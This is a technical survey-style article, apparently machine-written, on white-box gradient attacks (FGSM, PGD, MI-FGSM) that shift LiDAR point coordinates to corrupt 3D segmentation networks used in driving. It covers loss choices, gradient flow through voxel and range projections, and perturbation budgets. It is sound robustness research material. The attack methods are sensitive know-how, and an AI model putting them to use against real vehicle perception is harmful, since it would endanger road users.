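# Gradient-based attacks on LiDAR point coordinates: FGSM, PGD and momentum methods against 3D segmentation networks

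## LiDAR segmentation and the attack setting

A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser light, and a LiDAR segmentation network gives each measured point a label such as road, car or person. Self-driving cars and delivery robots can use these labels to tell drivable ground from the objects on it. An attacker who knows the network's internals can calculate small shifts in the points that make many of the labels wrong. Three well-known methods for doing this are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) and the Momentum Iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM). All three use the network's gradients, which are the rates at which its error changes as each input number changes.

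FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM all began as attacks on image classifiers. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, trace such attacks to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that slightly altered images could mislead deep networks. In 2019 several research groups extended the idea to point clouds, mostly ones showing a single object with a single label. Laser attacks on the object detectors of self-driving cars date from the same year. Attacks on LiDAR segmentation came later. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues searched for locations where placing an ordinary object would cause errors in a segmentation network, and by 2023 researchers had used all three methods to alter the point coordinates given to six such networks. Because this work started late, much of what people claim about LiDAR segmentation rests on experiments with single objects, detectors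 or photographs.

### The scan and its labels

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels at a constant speed, so the delay gives the distance, as Guesmi and Shafique explain in *Navigating Threats* (2024). A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the surface is 30 metres away. The distance and beam direction together give the point's x, y and z coordinates. The sensor also records intensity, the strength of the returning light, which depends on the surface.

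A rotating LiDAR sensor produces one scan per full turn. The dataset presented in *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019) contains 43,552 scans with 4,549 million points in total, or about 104,000 points per scan. Kim and Kaur (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that such point clouds are hard to process because the points are unordered, do not lie on a grid, and vary in density across the scene. An image attack changes the brightness or colour of pixels whose positions are fixed, whereas an attack on LiDAR coordinates moves the points themselves and so distorts the geometry of the scene.

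For N points and C classes, a segmentation network returns N × C scores, and each point gets its highest-scoring class. A classifier returns one label for the whole cloud, and an object detector returns a set of bounding boxes. Because a segmentation network labels every point, an attack can change some labels and leave others unchanged, so its success is a matter of degree.

The 2023 experiments used scans from SemanticKITTI. Behley and colleagues took recordings from an older driving benchmark, KITTI, made in and around Karlsruhe with a 64-beam Velodyne sensor, and had annotators label every scan, which took over 1,700 hours including checks. The annotators used 28 classes. Tests on single scans use 19, because Behley and colleagues drop three ill-defined classes and merge moving objects with stationary ones, which cannot be distinguished in a single scan. Sequences 00 to 10 are for training,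 except sequence 08, which is for validation, and sequences 11 to 21 are for testing. The test labels are not public. Scoring an attack requires labels, so experimenters use sequence 08, which has about 4,000 scans according to MMDetection3D's *SemanticKITTI Dataset* page.

### Four ways to process a cloud

Networks process the raw list of points in different ways, which determines how easily gradients can propagate back to the coordinates.

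Point-based networks work directly on the list of points. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) passes each point separately through the same small network, which turns its coordinates into a row of features. It then takes the maximum of each feature over all points (max pooling), so the order of the points makes no difference. The pooled row describes the whole cloud, and PointNet joins it to each point's own features to compute the class scores. PointNet has no step that relates a point to its neighbours, so *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) adds one. It picks centres spread far apart, groups the points within a set radius of each centre, runs a small PointNet on each group, and repeats the procedure on the centres. To label all the original points, it works back through the levels this creates, giving each point a distance-weighted average of the features at its nearest centres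 (three by default).

Voxel-based networks first sort the points into small cells, or voxels. MinkUNet builds on the sparse convolutions that Choy, Gwak and Savarese (2019) describe in *4D Spatio-Temporal ConvNets*. Their code divides each coordinate by the cell size and rounds down. With 5 cm cells, points at x = 1.02 m and x = 1.04 m both land in cell 20, and a point at x = 1.06 m lands in cell 21. Three-dimensional convolutions, which combine the features of neighbouring cells, then run only on the occupied cells. This saves a great deal of memory and computation because most of the space around a car is empty.

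Cylinder3D replaces the boxes with cells divided by radius, angle and height. These cells grow wider with distance, where the points are sparser. *Analysis of LiDAR Configurations on Off-road Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2023) gives the advantage of this design as a more even spread of points among the cells. According to *Point-to-Voxel Knowledge Distillation for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a small network first computes features for each point, max pooling merges the features within each cell, 3D convolutions then run on the cells, and a last module refines the result point by point. PolarNet also uses polar coordinates, but it flattens the scene into a view from above.

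Point-voxel networks process points and voxels in parallel. In SPVCNN, one branch applies convolutions to voxels and the other keeps separate features for every point, so the point branch can preserve detail that voxelization blurs.

Range-view networks turn the scan into an image with one row per laser beam and one column per horizontal angle. Behley and colleagues describe an early example, SqueezeSeg, which uses a spherical projection to map a full turn of the sensor onto a dense image. Each pixel corresponds roughly to one point, and the network segments the image with ordinary 2D convolutions. RangeNet++ and CENet are also range-view networks.

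The names for network families are loose. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) classifies SPVCNN as voxel-based, and Cylinder3D, usually called voxel-based, has point-wise parts at both ends. A claim about "voxel networks" therefore depends on which networks were tested. The 2023 experiments covered PointNet, PointNet++, MinkUNet, Cylinder3D, PolarNet and SPVCNN, but no range-view network. They also predate the range-view, range-point and plain transformer designs from 2025 and 2026 listed in the bibliography of *RaSFNet* (2026), a fusion network.

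### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write p for the coordinates of all N points, r for their intensities, y for their true labels and f for the network. The attacker looks for a displacement δᵢ for each point i, a vector of three numbers. Together these displacements form the perturbation δ, and the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(p+\delta,\; r),\; y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

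L is the segmentation loss, a single number that grows as the predicted labels get worse. The double bars denote a chosen measure of the perturbation's size, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. Size can be measured in several ways, in metres or in a network's own rescaled units, and these permit quite different movements. The attack leaves the intensities as the sensor recorded them.

The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the scan to raise the loss. This reverses training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed scans. A scan of 104,000 points has about 313,000 coordinates, far too many to search by trial and error. The gradient is useful because one backward pass through the network can estimate how changing each coordinate would affect the loss.

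Gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the maximum loss, because the loss has many local peaks and an attack may stop at a poor one. The damage an attack achieves is therefore a lower bound on the damage possible within the perturbation budget, and a network that withstands FGSM might still fail against a stronger attack.

The formula also assumes that a point keeps its true label after it moves. If the attacker shifts a point on a car door by two centimetres, its correct label is still "car". This assumption is reasonable for small budgets. It is less reliable beside a kerb, where road and pavement points lie next to each other, and even less so with budgets of tens of centimetres, which could move a point onto a different object. In these cases, the network may be penalised for predicting a label that fits the point's new position.

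### What the attacker knows and wants

These are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a network that has already been trained. Kim and Kaur treat data poisoning, which corrupts the training set, as a separate threat. The attacker here is also assumed to have white-box access, meaning access to the network's architecture, weights and gradients. This is realistic for published research networks, whose code and trained weights anyone can download, but it is a much stronger assumption for a network that a carmaker keeps private. In Naderi and Bajić's terms, a black-box attacker has access only to the network's inputs and outputs. Such an attacker may have to compute the perturbation on a surrogate, another network whose gradients are available, and hope that it transfers to the target.

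The attacker also needs a way to write altered coordinates into the data between the sensor and the network. The optimisation assumes this access and does not test whether a laser or a physical object could produce the same scan. The attacker needs the true labels y as well, which no sensor provides. A practical substitute is to run the network once on the clean scan and treat its predictions as the true labels. The more accurate the network is, the better this substitute works.

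An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label, and the formula above describes one. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong answer, for instance "road" for every point on a parked car, and lowers the loss measured against those chosen labels t:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(p+\delta,\; r),\; t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

The attacker can compute this loss over only the car's points and ignore the rest of the scene. Success at hiding one car is weak evidence that an attack can corrupt labels across the scene, and the reverse is also true.

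Moving points also differs from adding or removing them because a moved cloud keeps the same number of points in the same order. Each new point can therefore be compared with its original and scored against its label. SemanticKITTI's label files have exactly one entry per point. An added point has no true label, and a deleted one gets no prediction. Naderi and Bajić note that the usual norms don't work when the two clouds have different numbers of points, and that researchers then use measures such as the Chamfer distance, which matches each point to the nearest one in the other cloud. The networks may also react differently. Qi and colleagues prove for PointNet that a limited set of critical points determines the pooled features, so deleting other points, or adding new ones within certain limits, doesn't change those features. The theorem doesn't guarantee this when the critical points themselves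 move.

### mIoU and the robustness score

The standard measure of segmentation quality is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class c, count the points the network labels correctly (true positives, TP), the points of other classes that it wrongly puts in c (false positives, FP) and the points of c that it misses (false negatives, FN). Then average over the C classes:

$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}.$$

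Suppose a toy scan has 80 road points and 20 car points. On the clean scan, the network labels 76 road points and 15 car points correctly and assigns the rest to the other class. Under attack, it labels only 60 road points and 5 car points correctly.

| | Road IoU | Car IoU | mIoU | Share of points correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 76 / (76 + 5 + 4) = 0.894 | 15 / (15 + 4 + 5) = 0.625 | 0.760 | 91% |
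| Attacked scan | 60 / (60 + 15 + 20) = 0.632 | 5 / (5 + 20 + 15) = 0.125 | 0.378 | 65% |

The robustness score is the mIoU under attack divided by the mIoU on the clean scan, here 0.378 / 0.760, or about 0.50. A score of 1 means that the attack left the mIoU unchanged, and 0 means that no points in any class were labeled correctly under attack.

The robustness score is a ratio, so it should always be reported with the clean mIoU, which shows how well the network performed before the attack. In the 2019 tests by Behley and colleagues, PointNet reached an mIoU of 14.6% on SemanticKITTI and PointNet++ 20.1%, against 49.9% for the best range-view network they tried. A PointNet that fell from 14.6% to 13.1% would score 0.90 and seem robust, though it was nearly useless before the attack.

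The attacker's loss and the mIoU also weight classes differently. A loss averaged over points gives most of its weight to the common classes, which in SemanticKITTI are road, sidewalk, building, vegetation and terrain. The mIoU weights all 19 classes equally, so the rare motorcyclist class counts as much as road. An attack can therefore raise the loss substantially by changing the predicted labels of vegetation points, yet leave much of the mIoU intact. It can also lower the mIoU by several points if it changes a handful of predicted labels and wipes out a rare class.

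## The segmentation loss and its gradient with respect to coordinates

An attacker who wants to corrupt the labels of a whole scan must combine about 104,000 errors into one number, the loss, then compute how each coordinate affects it. How the loss adds up the errors determines which points the attack mainly targets. The gradient must then pass back through the network and the preprocessing steps, such as rescaling the scan and sorting its points into cells. Some of these steps let only part of the gradient through.

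### Cross-entropy and points that are already wrong

For each point i and class k, the network computes a raw score $s_{ik}$, or logit. The softmax function turns a point's scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{e^{s_{ik}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, takes the probability that the network gives to each point's true class and adds up the negative logarithms:

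$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_{i,y_i}.$$

Many implementations divide the sum by N, which rescales the gradient without changing its direction. A point whose true class has probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and a point whose true class has probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The loss on a single point has no upper limit, so an attacker can keep raising it long after the predicted label has changed.

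The derivative of the loss with respect to the true-class score is $q - 1$, where $q$ is the probability of the true class. A correctly labelled point with $q = 0.9$ therefore contributes a gradient of size 0.1, while a misclassified point with $q = 0.01$ contributes 0.99. Suppose that partway through an attack on 100,000 points, 60,000 are wrong with $q = 0.01$ and 40,000 are still right with $q = 0.9$. The wrong points contribute 60,000 × 0.99 = 59,400 to the total and the right ones 4,000, so about 94% of the total comes from points whose labels the attacker no longer needs to change.

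An attack on an image classifier has only one label to flip, so it has already succeeded by the time this gradient is largest. An attack on a segmentation network has many labels to flip, and those it has already flipped can dominate the gradient. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) proves bounds on the length of a pixel's gradient that rise steadily as q falls, and concludes that cross-entropy is a poor objective for attacking segmentation. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that misclassified pixels dominated the total loss in its attacks on photographs.

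This imbalance matters because moving one point also changes the scores of its neighbours, so the gradient at its coordinates is a sum of terms from many points. If a network handled every point in isolation, each coordinate would affect only one point's loss. Reweighting that point would change the length of its gradient but not the sign, and FGSM and its relatives use only the sign. The more a network mixes information between points, the more the terms from misclassified points can outweigh the others.

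The attacker's choice of labels also has some influence. With the true labels, some points are misclassified before the attack begins. If the attacker instead uses the network's own predictions on the clean input, every point starts as "correct", and the imbalance builds up only once predicted labels begin to flip.

### Losses that shift the weight

Researchers who attacked indoor point clouds in 2021 replaced cross-entropy with a margin between scores:

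$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\Big(s_{i,y_i} - \max_{k \neq y_i} s_{ik},\; 0\Big).$$

The attacker tries to lower M. If a point on a car scores 5 for "car" and 3 for "road", its next-best class, it contributes 2. Once "road" overtakes "car", it contributes nothing and drops out of the gradient. Every correctly labelled point has the same gradient, 1 on the true class and −1 on the runner-up, however confident the network is. Cross-entropy gives a point at q = 0.999 a weight of just 0.001, so it nearly ignores the most secure labels. (The published equations for the 2021 attack actually have the attacker raise M, which would make the correct labels more secure. The large drops in accuracy suggest that the code did the opposite.)

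Ignoring wrong points has a cost. Later steps keep moving them for the sake of their neighbours, and they can drift back to the right label. Gu and colleagues designed SegPGD, a version of PGD for image segmentation, with this in mind. It splits the loss into a part for correct pixels and a part for wrong ones:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} L_i \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

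Here $L_i$ is the cross-entropy of one pixel, $t$ is the current iteration and $T$ is the total number. In a run of 40 iterations, $\lambda$ starts at 0, so only correctly classified pixels contribute to the loss. At iteration 21 it is 0.25, and correct pixels have three times the weight of wrong ones. By iteration 40 it is 0.49, and the two weights are almost equal. Gu and colleagues report that fixing $\lambda$ at 0 works badly because misclassified pixels become correct again after a few iterations. A single-step attack doesn't have this problem, so their variant of FGSM uses only the correct pixels.

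*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) avoids the hard split by multiplying each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This weight is close to 1 for a confident correct prediction and falls smoothly towards 0 as the prediction moves away from the truth. Croce and colleagues propose two other losses. Masked cross-entropy sets the loss of every wrong pixel to zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions, has a gradient that vanishes without masking as q approaches 0. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) proposes a compromise that drops a wrong pixel only when the network gives its wrong class a probability of at least 75%. Barely wrong pixels stay in the loss because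 they are the most likely to flip back.

The table below shows how each loss distributes its weight across the 100,000 points of the scan above. The middle columns give the size of the gradient with respect to the true-class score, and the CosPGD row assumes that each point has only two plausible classes.

| Loss | Correct point, q = 0.9 | Wrong point, q = 0.01 | Share of total weight on wrong points |
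|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Score margin | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| SegPGD, iteration 1 of 40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| SegPGD, iteration 21 of 40 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 83% |
| CosPGD, cosine held constant | 0.099 | 0.010 | 13% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.034 | 0.023 | 50% |

In this example, SegPGD's correction soon becomes too weak, because a three-to-one weighting cannot offset a gradient that is ten times larger on the wrong points. With CosPGD, if the attacker also differentiates the cosine, the product of cosine and loss peaks at q of about 0.4 in the two-class case and then shrinks towards zero as q falls. Below that peak, increasing the product would push badly wrong points back towards their true class, so it is safer to treat the cosine as a constant at each step.

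Studies disagree about which remedy works best. Agnihotri and colleagues report that CosPGD beats SegPGD by a significant margin, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark for image models, describes CosPGD as the state of the art for pixel-wise tasks. Croce and colleagues found the reverse when they ran both attacks for 300 iterations on six image models at three budgets each. SegPGD left fewer pixels correct in all 18 cases. On one robustly trained model at the largest budget, CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct, SegPGD 45.3% and masked cross-entropy 31.5%. The last figure is partly due to a better optimiser, not only to the loss, because Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with an improved version of PGD.

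Croce and colleagues also address the mismatch between a loss averaged over points and the mIoU. A class's IoU cannot exceed the share of its points that the network labels correctly, since the IoU's denominator also includes false positives. An attacker can therefore lower an upper bound on the mIoU by dividing each point's loss by the number of points in its class. In a scan with 80 road points and 20 car points, each car point then counts four times as much as a road point. Among the five single attacks they compared, this balanced version of masked cross-entropy gave the lowest mIoU in 15 of 18 cases. It seems well suited to driving scans, where road and vegetation points vastly outnumber motorcyclist points.

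All of this evidence comes from photographs. The 2023 experiments on LiDAR segmentation maximised ordinary cross-entropy, with an added distance term to keep the shifts small. If misclassified points dominate the gradient on LiDAR scans, as misclassified pixels do on photographs, those experiments underestimate the damage possible within the same perturbation budget. The image results can't show by how much, because LiDAR networks combine information between points differently from how image networks combine it between pixels, and the attacker moves the points instead of changing pixel values.

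### From scores back to coordinates

Write $p_i$ for the coordinates of point i. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{jk}}\;\frac{\partial s_{jk}}{\partial p_i}.$$

The first factor comes from the loss, and the second covers everything between the coordinates and the scores, including the preprocessing. Preprocessing combines arithmetic on the coordinates with discrete choices, such as which cell a point belongs to or which points count as its neighbours. Automatic differentiation, which computes these gradients, differentiates the arithmetic and treats the outcome of each choice as a constant. The gradient therefore describes how the loss would change if a point moved and these choices stayed the same.

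Normalisation is the mildest case. Many point-based networks subtract a centre c from the coordinates and divide by a scale d:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i - c}{d}.$$

If c and d are constants, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 1/d. For d = 50 m, a shift of 2 cm becomes 0.0004 in the network's units. The factor is positive, so it doesn't change the gradient's sign, but it does change the step size in attacks whose steps are proportional to the gradient's length.

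However, c and d often depend on the scan. The centre may be the mean of all points, and the scale may be the distance to the farthest one. If the program computes them while loading the data, before differentiation starts, the gradient treats both as constants. Suppose the attacker moves every point 2 cm along x. The mean also moves by 2 cm, so the network receives the same input after renormalisation, but the gradient, computed with the old centre held constant, may predict a rise in loss. Moving the farthest point changes d and so rescales the whole cloud, but the gradient omits this effect. An attacker can fix both errors by including the normalisation in the differentiated code.

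### Neighbours that change when points move

Discrete choices matter more in networks that group points. PointNet++ describes the points in each group by their positions relative to the group's centre. The gradient flows through these relative positions but not through the choice of centres or the list of neighbours, which are index numbers. If the grouping radius is 0.20 m and an attacker pushes a neighbour from 0.19 m to 0.21 m from the centre, the gradient accounts only for the change in relative position. But the point also leaves the group, which removes its features from the pooled result.

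Sampling can also leave points with no gradient. RandLA-Net, a network for very large clouds, drops points at random, and a dropped point has no direct effect on later layers. In PointNet++, a point that is never chosen as a centre still affects the output when the network interpolates features back to the original points, because the interpolation weights depend on distance. Some implementations compute these distances in a routine with no backward pass, so no gradient reaches the point through the weights.

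The 2021 margin-loss paper examines the consequences by comparing attacks on coordinates with attacks on colours. It uses ResGCN-28, a network that repeatedly links each point to its nearest neighbours, and S3DIS, a dataset of indoor rooms in which every point has a colour. Each cloud had 4,096 points, and the network's clean accuracy was 85.9%. The table gives averages over the attacked clouds. The bounded attack adapts PGD and runs for 50 iterations. The unbounded attack has no fixed budget and includes the size of the perturbation in the loss.

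| Attack | Changed quantity | Accuracy after attack | Points changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Colour | 12.13% | 1,130 |
| Bounded | Coordinates | 16.49% | 2,994 |
| Unbounded | Colour | 9.04% | 1,635 |
| Unbounded | Coordinates | 27.63% | 4,065 |

The coordinate attack had to change more than twice as many points as the colour attack and still did less damage. The researchers attributed this to the grouping step, since over 88% of the points in the neighbour lists changed after the coordinate attack. Altering colours leaves the neighbour lists they examined intact, so the gradient better predicts what the network will compute. A combined attack on colours and coordinates was less effective than either bounded attack alone, leaving 31.14% accuracy.

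The 88% figure fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Freezing the neighbour lists and repeating the attack would have tested whether the coordinates became as easy to attack as the colours. Reshuffled neighbours make the outcome harder to predict, but they may also disrupt the network's predictions and so help the attacker. The coordinate attack still cut accuracy from about 86% to 16%. On the most resistant cloud, it was more effective than the colour attack, leaving accuracy at 47.88% compared with 67.65%.

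This attack also differs from the one on LiDAR scans. The researchers limited the number of points moved because coordinate ranges differ between networks. After each iteration they put the 100 least influential points back in place. An attacker with a budget of a few centimetres would instead move nearly every point a little. Ordinary LiDAR scans also record intensity rather than colour, so the finding that colour is more vulnerable than position doesn't carry over directly. In *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*, Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) later found the same ordering with a different method, which changed the most influential points of a chosen class. Colour changes to very few points were enough, whereas most of the networks required considerably larger changes in position.

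### Voxel cells

With voxel cells 0.1 m wide, a point at x = 1.24 m lies in cell 12, which runs from 1.2 to 1.3 m. It stays in cell 12 if the attacker moves it 0.02 m to 1.26 m, but lands in cell 13 if the attacker moves it 0.07 m to 1.31 m. The cell number changes only at cell boundaries, so its derivative with respect to x is zero inside each cell and undefined at the boundaries.

If cell numbers were the only input, the coordinates would have no gradient and none of the three attacks could start. Such a network could seem robust merely because the gradient is blocked. Many voxel-based networks also store features in each occupied cell, including the coordinates of the points inside or their offsets from the cell's centre, and the gradient flows through these features. It can therefore be used to estimate the effect of moving a point from 1.24 m to 1.26 m, which changes the stored value.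 But it does not capture the main effect of moving the point to 1.31 m, which is that cell 12 may become empty and cell 13 occupied, changing the pattern that the 3D convolutions work on.

Crossings are common even with small budgets. Suppose that points lie at random positions within cells of side a, and that the attacker shifts all three coordinates by the full budget ε, with ε smaller than a. The expected share of points that change cell is

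$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{a}\right)^3 .$$

With a 2 cm budget, this comes to 49% for 10 cm cells and 78% for 5 cm cells. A large part of the effect of a centimetre-scale attack therefore comes through the assignment of points to cells, which the gradient leaves out. This could help or hurt the attacker. Iterative attacks recover some of the lost information if the attacker reassigns the points to cells before computing each new gradient. The gradient is then correct for the current cells, though it still cannot predict the next crossing. An attacker who alters the stored features without reassigning the points creates an input that no real scan could produce, and may overestimate the damage.

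Each point's gradient also depends on how the network combines the points in a cell. If it averages their coordinates, each of the n points has 1/n of the same gradient, and a sign-based step moves them all in the same direction. If it takes the maximum of each feature, as Cylinder3D does, only the point with the largest value has a gradient for that feature. If it keeps only one point per cell, the others have no gradient and stay where they are.

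Cylinder3D and PolarNet first convert x and y to a distance from the sensor and an angle. This conversion is smooth and passes the gradient on, but the subsequent rounding to cell indices doesn't. A one-degree cell is about 9 cm wide at 5 m from the sensor and 87 cm wide at 50 m, so a sideways shift of a few centimetres often moves a nearby point into another cell but rarely does so for a distant one.

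The 2023 experiments tested one quantisation step separately. MinkUNet and SPVCNN normally round the coordinates and keep only one point for each distinct result before the main voxel stage. The main tests left this step out, so the researchers attacked both networks with and without it. The step made little difference, whether the attack moved points or injected new ones. Only MinkUNet became slightly more robust, in some settings. Removing duplicates evidently gives little protection. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because both versions of each network still sort the points into voxels afterwards.

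### Range images

A range-view network turns each point's direction into a pixel position. For an image W pixels wide, the column u and the distance ρ that the pixel stores are

$$u = \left\lfloor \frac{W}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{atan2}(y,x)}{\pi}\right)\right\rfloor, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2}.$$

The row depends on the vertical angle in a similar way. The gradient passes through ρ and any other values in the pixel, but not through the row or column number, because both involve rounding. With 1,024 columns, a pixel covers about 6 cm sideways at 10 m from the sensor and 31 cm at 50 m.

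When several points fall into one pixel, the projection usually keeps only the nearest. A 64 × 1,024 image has 65,536 pixels, while an average SemanticKITTI scan has about 104,000 points, so at least 37% of the points never enter the image. These points have no gradient, and the network's software must infer their labels from the surrounding pixels. The gradient also doesn't account for an attacker moving a hidden point in front of a visible one, which replaces the visible point in the image.

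Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, measured how well 3D attacks work after this projection. They attacked LENet, a small range-view network with an IoU of 0.527 on clean data. Attacking the 3D points reduced its IoU to 0.444, while attacking the range image directly reduced it to 0.365, almost twice the drop. They attribute the difference to the projection weakening 3D perturbations through rounding and geometric distortion.

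The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't confirm it, because the 3D attack may already have been weaker before the projection. Gkillas and colleagues describe the range-image attack in full, including its loss, update rule and clipping, but they don't report how they built the 3D attack, whether its gradient came from LENet, or how they matched the two budgets. They also give no unit for the range-image attack's budget.

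An attacker can also avoid most of the rounding by moving each point only along the laser beam that measured it, which keeps its direction and pixel the same. The change in distance then reaches the network intact, unless the point overtakes another in the same pixel. The range-image attack does much the same by adding a number to the distance in each pixel. The projection mainly rounds away sideways movement, so an attacker who can differentiate through it has good reason to avoid moving points sideways.

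### Do encoders filter out the attack?

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general objection to using FGSM and PGD on LiDAR. It argues that these methods ignore non-differentiable preprocessing such as voxelisation, and that they often produce point-wise noise which the encoder, the first stage of a detector, filters out. If this were also true of segmentation networks, small gradient-based shifts would be mostly harmless.

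The claim about preprocessing is only half right, because the choice of cell has no useful derivative but the features inside the cell do. The filtering claim appears without a citation in the paper's review of earlier work, and Chandorkar and colleagues didn't test it with FGSM or PGD. Their own results make it hard to accept in general, since another attack that shifts coordinates reduced one voxel-based detector's average precision for cars by 65.5% on one dataset and 91.0% on another. This shows that harmful coordinate shifts can pass through a voxel encoder, although that attack uses a loss designed for detectors, so PGD might not do as well.

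The word "noise" is also misleading here, because averaging suppresses random noise but not the coordinated shifts of a gradient-based attack. If four points in a cell each move 2 cm in a random direction along x, their mean typically moves by about 1 cm, and by less with more points. In an attack on a network that averages the coordinates in a cell, all four points have a gradient of the same sign, so they move together and the mean shifts by the full 2 cm. In the S3DIS experiments, random colour noise lowered ResGCN-28's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, while a calculated perturbation of the same average size lowered it by 79. That test changed colour in a network without voxels, so it supports the distinction between random and calculated changes but is little evidence about voxel encoders.

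The 2023 experiments provide more direct evidence for LiDAR segmentation. They ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM on voxel-based networks, and Cylinder3D, which has a voxel encoder, was the most vulnerable of the six networks to moved points. Encoders may well remove some of a perturbation, particularly when the shifts are too small to move a point into another cell and the network stores little besides the cell. But the experiments suggest that encoders don't remove most of it.

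## How far a point may move: norms, units and physical meaning

The same attack budget, such as 0.1, can allow movements that differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on its unit and its norm, which reduces many displacements to one number. Papers don't always give both, and without them readers can't tell whether an attack moves points by less than the sensor's own error or from one object to another.

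### Three limits on distance

The per-coordinate bound (L-infinity) limits each component of a point's displacement $\delta_i$ separately:

$$|\delta_{ix}| \le \epsilon,\quad |\delta_{iy}| \le \epsilon,\quad |\delta_{iz}| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Each point can then move anywhere inside a cube with sides of length 2ε, centred on its original position. The per-point L2 bound limits the straight-line distance instead, so the cube becomes a ball of radius ε:

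$$\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\delta_{ix}^2+\delta_{iy}^2+\delta_{iz}^2} \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The whole-cloud L2 bound gives all the points one shared allowance:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2^2} \le \epsilon.$$

At ε = 0.1 m, a point that moves to a corner of its cube travels √3 × 0.1 = 0.173 m. The whole-cloud bound, by contrast, depends on the number of points. If all 120,000 points of a dense scan move 0.1 m, the whole-cloud norm is √120,000 × 0.1, or about 34.6 m, which describes the same movement as a per-point budget of 0.1 m.

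| Budget for 120,000 points | Farthest that one point can move | Distance if all points move equally far |
|---|---|---|
| Per-coordinate, 0.1 m | 0.173 m | up to 0.173 m |
| Per-point L2, 0.1 m | 0.1 m | up to 0.1 m |
| Whole-cloud L2, 0.1 m | 0.1 m | up to 0.0003 m |
| Whole-cloud L2, 34.6 m | 34.6 m | up to 0.1 m |

As the last row shows, a shared allowance large enough to let every point move 10 cm also lets the attacker use all of it to move one point 34.6 m. At that distance, the point's original label means very little.

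The cube's sides follow the coordinate axes, so how far a point can move depends on the direction. With a 0.1 m budget, a point can move 0.1 m straight ahead but 0.141 m diagonally across the ground. If the car turns by 45 degrees, the same physical movement may go from forbidden to allowed. The per-point L2 bound is a ball, which allows the same distance in every direction regardless of how the axes are oriented.

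When an attack step takes the perturbation over budget, projection replaces it with the nearest allowed one. For the per-coordinate bound, this means clipping each component:

$$\delta_{ij} \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\delta_{ij}, -\epsilon),\, \epsilon\big), \qquad j \in \{x,y,z\}.$$

For the per-point bound, the attacker shortens any displacement that is too long and keeps its direction:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2}\right).$$

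For the whole-cloud bound, one factor shrinks every displacement together:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right).$$

Suppose an attack has moved a point by (0.15, 0.04, 0) m and ε is 0.1 m. Clipping each coordinate gives (0.10, 0.04, 0), which is 0.108 m long and points in a slightly different direction. The per-point projection gives (0.097, 0.026, 0), which is 0.1 m long and keeps the original direction. Under a whole-cloud bound, the result depends on how far all the other points have moved.

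### Few directions or a few outliers

Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, set out these three variants for point clouds and compared how they change the shape of single objects, each a cloud of 1,024 points. The per-coordinate variant takes the sign of each component of the loss gradient, as FGSM does. The per-point variant divides each point's gradient by its own length, so every point with a nonzero gradient moves the same distance. The whole-cloud variant divides all the gradients by the length of the whole cloud's gradient vector, so points with larger gradients move farther.

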